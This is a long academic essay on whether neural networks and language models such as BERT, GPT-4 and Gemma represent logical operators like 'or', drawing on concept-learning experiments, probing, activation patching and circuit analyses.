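A network that uses a shortcut on one dataset may still have the operator. If the shortcut is right for nearly every training example, training does little to correct it. Chang and Bergen (2024) leave models with such task-specific training out of their survey *Language Model Behavior* because the training can make a model rely on accidental patterns and even lose knowledge it had before. McCoy and colleagues also doubt that BERT lacked the necessary knowledge, since it could tell subjects from objects well enough to make verbs agree, yet it always accepted "The doctor saw the lawyer, so the lawyer saw the doctor".

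This reply is weaker against the results of McKenna and colleagues, whose models were not trained on an inference dataset. It also needs to be tested, or it could be used to excuse any failure. Researchers can retrain the network on data in which the shortcut no longer works and see whether it then uses the operator. They must leave some sentence forms out of the new training data, since the network could otherwise memorise the right answer for each form.

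McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS. BERT then scored 100% on all parts of HANS, so its design had not caused the original failure. In a further experiment, they left six of the 30 sentence patterns out of the retraining, including the invalid step from "A or B" to B. BERT now rejected that step 44% of the time, compared with 1% before, and still accepted every valid step from "A and B" to A. It therefore treated "and" and "or" differently, and had not just become more likely to reject inferences in general. But it still accepted the invalid "or" step more than half the time, so the result only weakly supports the view that BERT had a sound "or" before retraining.

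Even if retraining succeeded completely, it could have either created an operator or brought an existing one into use. Comparing the number of examples the network needs with the number a control network needs helps to distinguish the two, as it does with transfer between tasks. BERT received 30,000 examples, which is too many to show which happened.

The balancing experiment by Zhang and colleagues also had a mixed result. When they retrained BERT on problems in which the number of rules didn't help predict the answer, its accuracy on six-step label-priority problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Removing this shortcut helped, but others remained in the data, so we can't tell whether BERT would have learned the full procedure without them.

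## Inferring the operators from learning curves

A learner discovering a rule from examples makes mistakes that depend partly on which rules it tries first. Psychologists have used these mistakes to infer which operators people think with, and Loo and colleagues have applied the same method to language models.

### Short rules come first

A learner's *primitives* are the operators from which it builds its rules. With the primitives "and", "or" and "not", the rule "circle or blue" takes three symbols, two for the features and one for the operator. Exclusive "or", meaning "circle or blue but not both", takes at least eight, as in "(circle or blue) and not (circle and blue)". A learner that also has "xor", a primitive for exclusive "or", can write the same rule in three symbols, as "circle xor blue".

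A learner with "xor" as a primitive and one without it can both express all 16 truth functions, but the functions that are short to write differ between them. If learners prefer short rules, the one without "xor" should find exclusive "or" harder than inclusive "or", and the one with "xor" should find them equally hard. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) use this contrast to explain their method in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*. They point out that neither rule is simpler in an absolute sense, so which rules people find harder is a clue to people's primitives.

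The two learners should also make different mistakes on the way to the same rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each rule and updates it as labelled objects arrive. Suppose it is choosing only between inclusive and exclusive "or", halves a rule's starting probability for each extra symbol, and assumes that half of all labels are coin flips. Each rule then gives a probability of 3/4 to the label it predicts and 1/4 to the opposite one, so every blue circle labelled "not wudsy" triples the odds in favour of exclusive "or". Other objects don't change the odds, because both rules predict the same label for them.

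| Blue circles seen | Inclusive : exclusive, without "xor" | Inclusive : exclusive, with "xor" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| 1 | 32 : 3 | 1 : 3 |
| 2 | 32 : 9 | 1 : 9 |
| 3 | 32 : 27 | 1 : 27 |
| 4 | 32 : 81 | 1 : 81 |

A learner without "xor" should mislabel the first four blue circles, while a learner with it has to guess on the first one and should get the rest right. One random object in nine is a blue circle, so the errors of the learner without "xor" would continue for about half of a 75-object sequence.

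The method compares only sets of primitives that researchers have written down, and those primitives are nearly always classical. The best fit can therefore show that a learner treats exclusive "or" as simple, but it can't show that the learner's "or" has a partial role or depends on content unless the candidates include an operator of that kind.

### The primitives that fit people best

In the experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, 1,596 people tried to work out what "wudsy" meant in an alien language. They saw 25 random sets of one to five objects, about 75 objects in all. For each set they marked the objects they thought were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. The 108 rules ranged from "blue" to "same shape as another object which is blue or green". Each rule had two sequences of objects, and about 20 people saw each sequence.

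People found "circle and blue" easier to learn than "circle or blue", although the two are equally long. This may be because "circle and blue" is true of far fewer objects, so a positive example rules out more alternatives, and not because "and" is more basic. To account for such differences, the researchers compared people's performance with that of a full model of learning instead of ranking the rules by difficulty.

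Their model is a *probabilistic language of thought* (pLoT). It builds rules from given primitives, gives longer rules a lower starting probability, and scores them against the labels seen so far using Bayesian inference. It also allows for random labels and for forgetting. The researchers fitted its settings to people's answers on one of the two sequences for each rule and tested it on the other. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each version of the model explained for the Boolean rules. "Iff" (short for "if and only if") is true when its two parts have the same truth value, so it is the negation of exclusive "or".

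| Primitives or method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| and, or, not, implies, iff | 88% |
| and, or, not, iff | 88% |
| and, or, not | 87% |
| "neither ... nor" only | 85% |
| "not both" only | 84% |
| and, or, not, implies, iff, with no preference for short rules | 77% |
| similarity to earlier examples | 55% |
| single features, with no operators | 54% |

The large gaps in this table are between models that build rules and models that don't. The similarity model did badly, which is evidence against one simple version of the idea that people label by resemblance. The choice among Boolean primitives made much less difference. The researchers' main measure was the probability that the model gave to people's answers on the new sequences. The version in the first row scored best on this measure, significantly better than "not both" or "neither ... nor" alone, but not significantly better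 than plain "and", "or" and "not". However, "and", "or" and "not" predicted the average difficulty of each rule better than the full set did (70% against 60%).

The data are good evidence that people don't build everything from "not both". But they don't show whether people have a separate primitive for "iff", which would also give them a short way to write exclusive "or".

To account for rules about other objects in the set, Piantadosi and colleagues added four families of quantifiers and tried them in every combination. The best combination, "all", "some" and "at most one", explained 66% of the variation over all 108 rules, compared with 58% for the Boolean primitives alone. Adding quantifiers over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the objects share", made every combination worse.

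The fit may be weaker because the model has the wrong quantifiers or because people vary more on hard rules. Many people also never found the right rule and seem to have settled on a Boolean one that was nearly as good. Plain "blue", for instance, gives the right answer most of the time when the rule is "blue, and another object has the same shape". Most of the quantified rules therefore did little to distinguish the candidates. The clearest evidence for quantifiers came from a few rules such as "another object has the same colour", which people learned fairly quickly and which no Boolean combination of an object's own features can express.

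### Small networks with no primitives

A learner may not contain logical formulas even if its order of difficulty follows their length. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) give a good reason for this caution in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*. They used 16 objects, one for each combination of four yes/no properties, and all 65,536 ways of dividing them into members and non-members. For each division they trained 25 small networks, with two inner layers of 16 units, and measured the average error during training.

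They also worked out the shortest formula for each division in 358 languages, each with a different set of Boolean primitives. For each language, they compared the divisions' order by formula length with their order by difficulty for the networks, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.77.

The correlation dropped sharply in languages with a primitive for exclusive "or" or "iff". The rule "an odd number of the four properties hold" takes seven symbols with "xor", but more than 30 with only "and", "or" and "not". Rules of this kind are hard for networks to learn, so a language in which they are short predicts the wrong order of difficulty.

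No one had given these networks any primitives. Carcassi and Szymanik suggest that formula length and network difficulty may both track the complexity of the function itself. They cite work showing that networks with random weights already tend to compute functions that are true of very few or very many inputs, and functions with regular patterns. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025) calculates a network's prior probabilities for Boolean functions, in the same Bayesian terms as the pLoT. A network's preference for simple rules is therefore weak evidence that it builds them from symbols.

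*The Boolean Language of Thought Is Recoverable from Learning Data* (2023), by the same two researchers, addresses the reverse problem of inferring the primitives from learning data. This inference assumes that the learner has one of the candidate languages. If applied to the small networks from 2022, a search for the best language would still select the one with a correlation of 0.77, but it would be wrong to say that the networks were using it.

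The comparison with people is also unsettled. Carcassi and Szymanik note that evidence from learning data that people have "xor" or "iff" as a primitive would count against a simple network as a model of people. The best versions of the pLoT include "iff", but their margin over the other versions is too small to decide the matter.

### Language models on the same task

Loo and colleagues gave ten language models the task in text form, with objects described by phrases such as "small blue rectangle". Of the 112 rules they count in the original materials, 34 need only Boolean operators (the *propositional* rules) and 78 also need first-order ones. The models saw the same sequences as people had, along with the correct labels for all earlier sets. The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects. It includes a refitted pLoT model and a second run of GPT-4, described below, in which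 the model also had to state its rule.

| Learner | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4, stating its rule | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| pLoT model | 99.4% | 88.1% |

On propositional rules, the best models were at least as accurate as people. The first-order scores are harder to interpret, because a learner can score well on many of these rules without knowing them. For "the only blue object in the set", the pLoT model's best rule was "larger than itself", which no object satisfies. That rule still fitted 86% of the labels, because most objects aren't the only blue one in their set.

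Kevin Ellis had earlier reported that GPT-4 was far less accurate than people on the same task with the same objects, and that its answers explained only about 42% of the variation in people's answers. He got his best results by combining a language model with a Bayesian model. Loo and colleagues point to differences between the prompts. Ellis's prompt grouped the earlier objects by label and included examples of possible rules, while Loo and colleagues' prompt listed each object with its label and included no examples. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4 between the two studies.

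They tried to repeat their result in March 2025, using GPT-4 under the same version name as in April 2024. Accuracy on late propositional objects was again 98.7%, but accuracy on late first-order objects fell from 73.7% to 69.3%. They attribute the drop to a change in the model. But the new prompt also asked for a description of the rule, and in 2024 that request had coincided with a similar drop. Without access to a fixed copy of GPT-4, no one can tell which explanation is right or settle the conflict with Ellis.

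### The rules that GPT-4 stated

In a second experiment, Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe its rule before labelling each new set, because high accuracy alone does not show which rule a model is using. They converted the descriptions into code and checked whether the code gave the same labels as GPT-4. It did for 96.3% of the objects with propositional rules, and for 95.5% in a sample of 16 first-order rules.

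They take this agreement as evidence that the stated rule and the labels come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels, so it could have derived the labels from the written rule. The agreement shows that GPT-4 can apply a rule it has written down. It is weaker evidence about the first experiment, where the model wrote no rule and was more accurate.

By the last set, GPT-4's stated rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the propositional rules (15 of 34), compared with 82.4% (28 of 34) for the pLoT model's most probable rule. A rule counted as equivalent if it fitted every label seen so far. This criterion is slightly lenient for both, because 75 random draws miss one or two of the 27 objects on average, and a rule could be wrong about those objects and still count.

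Some of the failures also come from the examples. "Circle implies blue" and "not blue implies not circle" are the same truth function. GPT-4 and the pLoT model both found an equivalent rule for the second wording but not for the first, where they settled on rules that fitted 93% of the labels. The two wordings came with different sequences of objects, and each rule had only one sequence, so a miss may reflect an unlucky sequence as much as a missing operator.

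GPT-4 stated longer rules than the pLoT model did. For "circle or blue" it gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which picks out the same 15 objects. It did not find a good description for any of the three exclusive "or" rules. For "circle xor blue" it gave "((large green) or (medium yellow)) circle", which fitted 71% of the labels. The pLoT model's rule used "iff" and fitted all of them.

As Loo and colleagues acknowledge, the English wording of a rule does not show whether GPT-4 was using an inclusive or exclusive "or". For example, no object can satisfy two parts of "blue or (yellow or green circle)", because no object has two colors, so the rule picks out the same objects under either reading. Of the 13 propositional rules they print, 11 contain "or", and in ten of those the parts cannot overlap. The exception is "green or triangle", which should include green triangles only if "or"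 is inclusive.

On first-order rules, GPT-4's final rule was never equivalent to the true one, while the pLoT model's was equivalent 22.7% of the time. None of GPT-4's final rules used a quantifier, and in the sample of 16, only 4.4% of the rules it stated along the way did. When the true rule was "same colour as another object", GPT-4 gave "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))". No list of this kind could be right, because the same object can satisfy the true rule in one set and not in another.

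GPT-4 may still have had "all" and "some", and failed because the task gives a learner little reason to expect that an object's label depends on its neighbours. Loo and colleagues raise the possibility that people also string features together, as GPT-4 does. That would help explain why the pLoT model with quantifiers fits people less well. People's descriptions of the rules could have tested this, but Piantadosi and colleagues found the ones they collected too ambiguous to analyse. For example, people wrote "tallest" both for rules that allowed ties and for rules that did not.

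### Tuning a model to human answers

In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues asked whether a model learns as people do, object by object. They trained Gemma 7B further on the proportion of people who had called each object wudsy, and justified this by pointing out that the pLoT model's settings were also fitted to human answers. They tested the model on new sequences of objects for the same rules.

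After this tuning, Gemma's answers explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, and rule by rule it matched people significantly better than the pLoT model did. A copy of Gemma tuned on the correct labels instead was right on 92.7% of the late objects but explained only 57.6% of the variation, so learning the rules is not enough to reproduce people's mistakes. When the first tuned Gemma learned a rule, its learning curve usually resembled people's, whereas the pLoT model sometimes learned a rule with a curve unlike theirs.

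The comparison is uneven. The pLoT model has about 40 adjustable settings, while tuning changed about 2% of Gemma's parameters, or more than 100 million numbers. Testing on new sequences protects against simple memorisation of answers, but Gemma was tuned on people's responses to each of these rules, so it could have learned, for example, that people do badly on a certain rule and in what way.

The fourth experiment addresses part of this problem. The researchers tuned another copy of Gemma on 92 of the rules and tested it on the other 20. It matched people on those 20 about as well as the copy tuned on all 112, so knowledge of the particular rules cannot account for the whole result. But at least one of the 20 test rules was logically equivalent to a training rule. The test rule "circle xor (not blue)" and the training rule "not (circle xor blue)" are both true of blue circles and of objects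 that are neither blue nor circles, and false of everything else. A stricter test would put all wordings of the same truth function in either the training set or the test set.

Two further test rules need a kind of quantifier absent from the other 112. Under the "majority" rule, an object is wudsy if its colour is the most common in its set; under the "minority" rule, it is wudsy if its colour is the least common. Tuning on the 112 rules made almost no difference here. Adding the minority rule to the tuning raised the variation explained for the majority rule only from 0 to 22%, and there was just one sequence of objects for each rule. Tuning seems to carry over to new combinations of familiar operators but hardly at all to a new operator. Loo and colleagues think tuning is more likely to have changed how readily Gemma used concepts it already had than to have taught it new ones.

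### From matching answers to matching operators

Loo and colleagues conclude that something in the language models differs from the pLoT model and is closer to human thinking, so the language models are unlikely to be merely implementing the pLoT model. A pLoT model has two parts, a set of primitives and a procedure that searches for rules and scores them. Loo and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot determine whether the language models differ in the primitives, the procedure, or both.

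Even the claim that something differs depends on combining results from two networks. The unusual rules came from GPT-4, and the close match with people came from Gemma. No one has shown that the tuned Gemma builds rules the way GPT-4 does, or that GPT-4 makes human-like errors as it learns.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to this whole style of argument, in which researchers go from a model's performance to claims about the mind. An abstract for a talk on their paper at the University of Basel (2021) explains that the reasoning looks like a valid inference from "if p then q" and p to q, but really affirms the consequent. In this case the argument would run as follows:

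1. If a network has the same operators as people, its answers match theirs.
2. Its answers match theirs.
3. So it has the same operators as people.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, because a network with other operators might also match people. This objection applies equally to the pLoT model. Loo and colleagues defend their reading of Gemma by pointing out that researchers had interpreted the pLoT model's good fit in the same way.

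An invalid argument can still provide some evidence. A match supports shared operators to the extent that it would be surprising without them:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match, if the operators are shared) / P(match, if they are not)

If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, a match would turn even odds into 9 to 1. If they were 0.9 and 0.6, the odds would rise to only 3 to 2. Training a flexible network on human answers makes a match likely whatever operators it has, which raises the second probability. Carcassi and Szymanik's result also supports a higher second probability, because the order of difficulty for their small networks matched formula length even though the networks contained no formulas. The 84.8% is therefore good evidence that Gemma can predict people's answers, but weak evidence that it uses people's operators to do so.

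### Designs that would separate the explanations

The simplest way to test the operators separately from the search for a rule is to give the model the rule. Researchers could tell it that "wudsy" means "a circle or blue" and ask it to label all 27 objects. Suppose it had called blue circles "not wudsy" when it learned the rule from examples. If it still does so when given the rule, the problem lies in its "or" operator or in how it interprets the word "or". If the errors disappear, they came from the search. Researchers could give people the same test. They could also test the rules GPT-4 states by having a fresh copy of the model apply each one without seeing the examples that led to it.

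The objects should also change. The parts of GPT-4's rules mostly don't overlap, so a better sequence would use features from different dimensions, such as colour and size, and include many objects that satisfy both parts of an "or". The existing data allow a small version of this test, which would take every stated rule with overlapping parts, such as "green or triangle", and check how GPT-4 labelled the objects that satisfy both. There could be a consistent error on those objects despite the average agreement of 96.3%.

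Search and scoring can also be tested separately with two versions of a hybrid system like Ellis's. In one, the language model could propose rules and a Bayesian program choose among them, and in the other they could swap roles. If human-like errors appear only when the language model proposes, they probably come from which rules it generates readily, and if they appear only when it chooses, they probably come from how it weighs the evidence.

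A more direct test of primitives would teach the learner a new one. A researcher could teach it a short word for exclusive "or", have it practise until it uses the word correctly, and then set new rules that use exclusive "or" with other features. If the learner builds rules from symbols and prefers short rules, these should become much easier to learn. A control group would practise a word for something already short, such as "and", to show how much of the gain comes from practice alone. This test improves on correlating difficulty with length because it changes a rule's length while keeping its truth table, and so its complexity as a function, the same.

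The tuning result needs its own control. Researchers could simulate participants with known mechanisms: one that builds every rule from "not both", one whose "or" is exclusive, and one that labels by similarity. They would then tune a copy of Gemma on each participant's answers, as before, and measure how well it predicts that participant's answers on rules with new truth tables. If the copies match all three as well as Gemma matched people, a close match is almost no evidence about operators. If Gemma can be tuned to imitate a learner with classical operators but not the others, its match with people would be better evidence that its operators are like people's.

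## Finding the operator inside the network

A network with different operators can still match people's answers, so answers alone may not show which operators it has. When a model's weights are public, a researcher can also read its internal state and change it. To look for a learned "or" that joins p and q, the steps are:

1. **Locate the truth values.** Run the network on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether p is true, and find the layers and word positions where this difference affects the answer. Do the same for q.
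2. **Probe them.** Train a *probe*, a small classifier, to read each truth value from the internal state at those places.
3. **Patch them.** Replace the part of the state that carries one truth value with the same part from a prompt where that value is different. Compare the answer with the truth table, and do this for every row.
4. **Repeat** with new subject matter, with p and q in the other order, and with "or" nested inside other operators.

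### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network stores p and q along perpendicular directions of its internal state, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". As in a McCulloch-Pitts net, a unit that fires when p + q exceeds 1.5 computes "and", and one that fires when p + q exceeds 0.5 computes "or".

Exclusive "or" needs a further nonlinear step. For example, a later unit can subtract the output of the "and" unit from that of the "or" unit. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) gives a construction for any truth function that is true on at least one row. A separate unit recognises each true row, and an "or" unit fires when any of those units does. Both designs produce the truth table for exclusive "or", but they use different intermediate units.

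The units in trained networks usually have graded outputs. Let the "and" unit output p + q − 1, or 0 if that is negative. It still matches the truth table when p and q are 0 or 1, but for inputs of 0.9 and 0.7 it outputs 0.6. A truth function of two values has no row for this case, so the table can't tell us whether 0.6 is right. Two other graded versions of "and", which multiply the inputs or take the smaller one, also match all four rows:

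| p | q | Sum minus 1 | Product | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.7 |

The differences matter when the network has to classify a value as true or false. Suppose later units treat anything above 0.5 as true, and p is 0.7. Then p counts as true, but "p and p" counts as false if the network uses the sum or the product, and true if it takes the smaller value. Nesting can increase the difference, since "(p and p) and p" falls to 0.1 with the sum. A researcher should therefore also set p and q to values between 0 and 1, by adding only a fraction of a direction to the state.

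### What a probe can show

A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state and compares it with a threshold. In the small network, a probe could read p perfectly, and it could also read "p or q" perfectly before any unit had combined the two, because the probe can do the adding and thresholding itself. Its success therefore wouldn't show that the network computes "or". This kind of probe cannot compute exclusive "or" from separate directions for p and q, so reading it successfully would be better evidence that an earlier layer had combined them.

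*Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) studies a stricter kind of reading called an *exact readout*, which is a weighted sum, plus a constant if needed, that equals 1 whenever a statement is true and 0 whenever it is false. If "circle" has an exact readout, so does "not a circle", because subtracting the first readout from 1 gives the second. But "circle and blue" may not have one, even when "circle" and "blue" both do.

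Quigley shows this with four people who may or may not write and may or may not be published, and the same argument works for objects. Let a, b, c and d be the vectors for a blue circle, a red circle, a blue square and a red square. If the vectors have only as many dimensions as exact readouts of "circle" and "blue" require, they must form a parallelogram:

a − b − c + d = 0

The readouts for the four objects must then satisfy the same equation, because a weighted sum preserves it and any constant cancels out. We can check each statement by putting its truth values into the equation:

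| Statement | a | b | c | d | a − b − c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not a circle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| circle and blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| circle or blue (inclusive) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| circle or blue (exclusive) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The last three statements fail, so they have no exact readout from these vectors. The network could still compute "circle and blue" by reading the two features separately and multiplying the results, so the lack of an exact readout for a compound is not evidence that the network lacks the operator. With more dimensions, the four vectors need not form a parallelogram, and "circle and blue" can then have an exact readout.

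Quigley also tested two older collections of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, each with 300 dimensions. A threshold could separate the true cases from the false ones for most of the properties tested, but no property had an exact readout. Separation is easy with this many dimensions. One test used 532 words, and if that many vectors are in general position in 300 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate "true" from "false" under about 99.9% of all possible labellings. A probe that fits its training examples is therefore almost no evidence that the vectors encode the property.

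Quigley's probes did better than that. On words left out of its training, a typical probe ranked a word with the property above a word without it about 95% of the time. The researcher should likewise test a probe for truth values on sentences with subject matter and wording that it was not trained on. The researcher should also train probes on shuffled labels, to see how well a probe can do when the labels carry no information.

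A probe can pass these checks by decoding information that the network doesn't use. For example, a network could store both p and q but answer "p or q" by copying p. A probe would decode q perfectly, although changing q would never change the answer. Similarly, in Laubrock's experiments on real models, probes could decode the truth of negated statements even when the models' answers did not reflect it.

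### Patching every row

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run as one in which the network processes a prompt in the usual order, except that a substitute replaces the value it would have computed at a chosen layer and position. The computation then continues, so the substitute affects later steps.

The substitute normally comes from a second prompt, and that prompt determines what the patch tests. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the two prompts to differ only in the component being studied, such as the value of one fact or the definition of one rule. If the second prompt also changed the subject from circles to keys, the patch would carry both changes, and no one could tell which one affected the answer.

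Suppose p is false and a patch makes it true. The table shows what should happen to the answer for "p or q" when the network uses each of three operators, or just copies p.

| Value of q | Inclusive "or" | Exclusive "or" | "And" | Copies p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false → true | false → true | stays false | false → true |
| true | stays true | true → false | false → true | false → true |

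Patching p while q is true separates inclusive "or" from exclusive "or" and from copying p, because inclusive "or" predicts no change in the answer and the other two predict a flip. Researchers often look for patches that flip the answer, since a flip proves that the patch did something, but when q is false all three operations predict the same flip. The researcher still needs the result with q false to show that the patch reaches p, because a patch in the wrong place also produces no change.

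*THEIA* (2026) has an unusually clean example of a flip. The network learned a three-valued logic, with "true", "false" and "unknown", and its designers built it in modules, so they knew where to find the value of each part. They compared "true or false" with "unknown or false" and kept everything else identical. When they copied the vector for the first part of "unknown or false" into "true or false", the answer changed from "true" to "unknown" in all 4,719 pairs that the network had classified correctly before the patch.

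This is strong evidence that the answer depends on that vector. It is weaker evidence that the network computes "or", because the reported patches cover only cases where the second part is false, and in those cases the correct answer is the value of the first part. A complete test would also make the second part true and check that the answer stays "true" whatever the patch does to the first part.

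Patching also needs controls:

- **Same value, different wording.** Copy the state from a prompt where p has the same truth value. The answer should not change.
- **An irrelevant change.** Change the object's size, or add a random vector as large as the real patch. If the answer still flips, the patch may only be disrupting the network.
- **A question about p itself.** After making p true, ask the network whether p is true. If it still answers "no" but now accepts "p or q", the patch may have changed the answer directly.
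- **Several places at once.** If one patch does nothing, the network may hold a second copy of the value elsewhere. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs* reports that the retrieval of facts is redundant and spread over separate places, and truth values could be too.

### What the classical operator and the four alternatives predict

Changing the network's states for p and q and then reading its state for "p or q" tests the truth table. A network that has learned only part of the operator's inferential role can still pass this test, so the researcher also has to patch in the other direction to test the elimination inference. With the network's state for "p or q" held at "true", making p false should make it accept q.

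| What the network has | What patching should find |
|---|---|
| Classical operator | Every patch has the effect that the truth table predicts, including with new subject matter, order and nesting |
| Partial role | Making p true makes "p or q" true, but with "p or q" held true, making p false does not lead to q |
| Restricted domain | The patches work as predicted on some inputs, such as simple sentences, and fail on others, such as nested ones |
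| Content effect | The same change in truth value has different effects for different subjects, and changing only the plausibility of q can change the answer |
| Resemblance or co-occurrence | No change to p's truth value has a consistent effect, but changing the words or the most similar earlier example does |

The network may store the truth values somewhere else when a sentence is longer or in a different order, so the researcher has to locate them again before treating a failure on new material as evidence for the restricted domain.

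Nesting raises a further problem because the network must compute the inner compound and then use the result. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested this with invented operators, such as "BLIF", which is true only when its first part is true and its second is false. The prompt included the truth table, so the models did not have to learn the operator. Three models were always right when the operator occurred once. When it occurred twice, as in "(A BLIF B) BLIF C", accuracy fell to 92.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 86.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 72.5% for GPT-4o.

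These are older models, and their accuracy also depended on notation. When the prompt defined the operators in computer code, GPT-4o scored 72% with one operator and 93.5% with two. Patching could help explain such errors in an open model. A researcher could insert the correct value of the inner compound and check whether this corrects the outer answer. If it does, the network can apply the operator to that value, and the fault is in computing the inner result or passing it on.

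### Operators in an invented code

In an early study, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) looked for operators in messages that a network had made up. They trained a network with two halves on a communication game. The "speaker" half received a scene with up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and produced a message of 64 numbers. The "listener" half received the message and the unmarked scene, and had to pick out the targets. Neither half received any human language in training.

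To find out what a message meant, the researchers gave it to the listener along with other scenes and recorded which objects it picked. For example, if the listener picked the green objects in every scene, the message meant "green". They then collected pairs of messages with opposite meanings and fitted a single linear map, N, to turn each message into its opposite as closely as possible. For "and" and "or", they fitted a separate map M so that Mf + Mf′ approximated the message that combined f and f′ with that operator.

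On new messages, they compared the listener's choices with the choices that logic predicts:

| Operator | Single objects | All objects in a scene | All objects in all sampled scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| or | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| and | 90% | 56% | 37% |

The last column is low partly because one wrong object in any scene counts as a failure. Still, fewer than half of the negated messages behaved exactly like the negation. The 90% for "and" is weaker evidence than it would be alone, because a rule that accepted only exact copies of the original targets agreed with the listener on 81% of objects.

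The form of the map limits how it can represent "and" and "or". "A and A" means the same as A, so combining f with itself should give f back. This requires 2Mf = f for every message, which holds only if M halves every vector. The same is true of "or", so the two operators would have the same map. An approximate solution may still be possible because the listener may treat different vectors alike, but Andreas and Klein conclude that linear maps do not always approximate these operators well.

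The experiment goes further than a probe because the listener responded to the altered messages. The result is good evidence that messages with opposite meanings are related in a regular way. But Andreas and Klein applied N themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the speaker ever computes one message from the other. They also left nesting for later work.

### Circuits for "or" and for syllogisms

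More recent studies look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is both necessary and sufficient for a task. *A Implies B* (2024) searched for one in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, using problems with two rules and three facts. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the prompt asks whether C is true.

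The models had learned from examples in the prompt to begin their answers with the relevant fact, here "A is true". To study the choice of that first letter, the researchers changed the question from C to E, which makes D the right first letter, and copied the output of each attention head from one version to the other. The heads that moved the model towards the other letter fell into four groups. One finds the rule the question is about, another moves that information to the place where the answer begins, a third picks out the relevant facts, and the last selects the letter.

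In Gemma-2-9B, these groups contained 13 heads. When only those heads responded to the real question and all the others kept their values from the altered one, the model's preference for the right letter was 94% of its normal size. Leaving out the fact-processing heads reduced it to 17%, and leaving out any one of the other groups made the model prefer the wrong letter.

This shows where in the model the computation happens, but not that the model has an "or" operator. The researchers tested the two smaller models only on rules with "or". In the example above, a head that attends to a fact marked "true" among A and B would find the right letter without computing a truth function. Accuracy was also limited, at about 83% for Gemma-2-9B and 70% for Mistral-7B.

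The evidence is more direct for Gemma-2-27B, which had to handle both "and" and "or". Some of its heads attend especially to those two words. When the researchers swapped "and" for "or" in the second prompt, patching these heads strongly changed the answer. A full test would repeat this for all four combinations of truth values of A and B. Swapping the operator should change the truth value of the condition when exactly one of A and B is true, and leave it unchanged otherwise.

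The study also trained small three-layer networks on the same problems. They were nearly always right but had no such clear division of labour, and a partial answer could already be read after the second layer. Two networks can therefore solve the same "or" problems in different ways, even when their answers hardly differ.

For "all", *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) looked for a circuit that completes syllogisms with letters in place of categories, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The circuit was still necessary when familiar categories replaced the letters, and it carried over to other forms of syllogism. This counts against the model handling each subject separately. But a circuit can be necessary for every subject and also receive information about plausibility, which would fit the overlap Bertolazzi and colleagues found between the validity and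 plausibility vectors. Completing a valid argument also doesn't test whether the model would reject an invalid one.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces* applies similar methods to written proofs. It patches the text of a rule to find heads that read the rule, and patches the word before a choice to find heads that select a premise. It uses *path patching*, which changes only what one head passes to another, to measure how much information flows between them. The same approach could help with "or" by testing whether information about p and q reaches the answer through the same heads.

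### Why order can matter

"A or B" and "B or A" have the same truth table, but a network may treat them differently. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, traced one such effect to its source. They used sentences that repeat one of the options:

> She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France.

If "or" is classical, the second "France" in "France or Spain, or Germany or France" adds nothing. The repetition sounds natural, though, after a sentence saying that someone will attend a philosophy programme in France or Spain, or a mathematics programme in Germany or France. When people had to supply the last word, 72.3% repeated the earlier option after such a sentence, compared with 28.2% after a plain list of places. Most of the 12 language models tested, which had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

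The researchers then patched the state at one "France" into another, ambiguous "France" later in a text. The model became more likely to continue with "for physics" if the state came from the "France" linked to physics, and with "for math" if it came from the one linked to mathematics. The word was the same in both cases, so the state must also have carried information about the word's context.

The models repeated the option less often when the order of the places differed between the context and the sentence. Boguraev and colleagues explain this with *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. In Llama2-7B, these heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the context when "Germany" and "France" appeared in the same order in both sentences, and much less when the order was reversed. The researchers found no significant effect of order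 in 326 people, but they suspect that noisy data may have hidden one.

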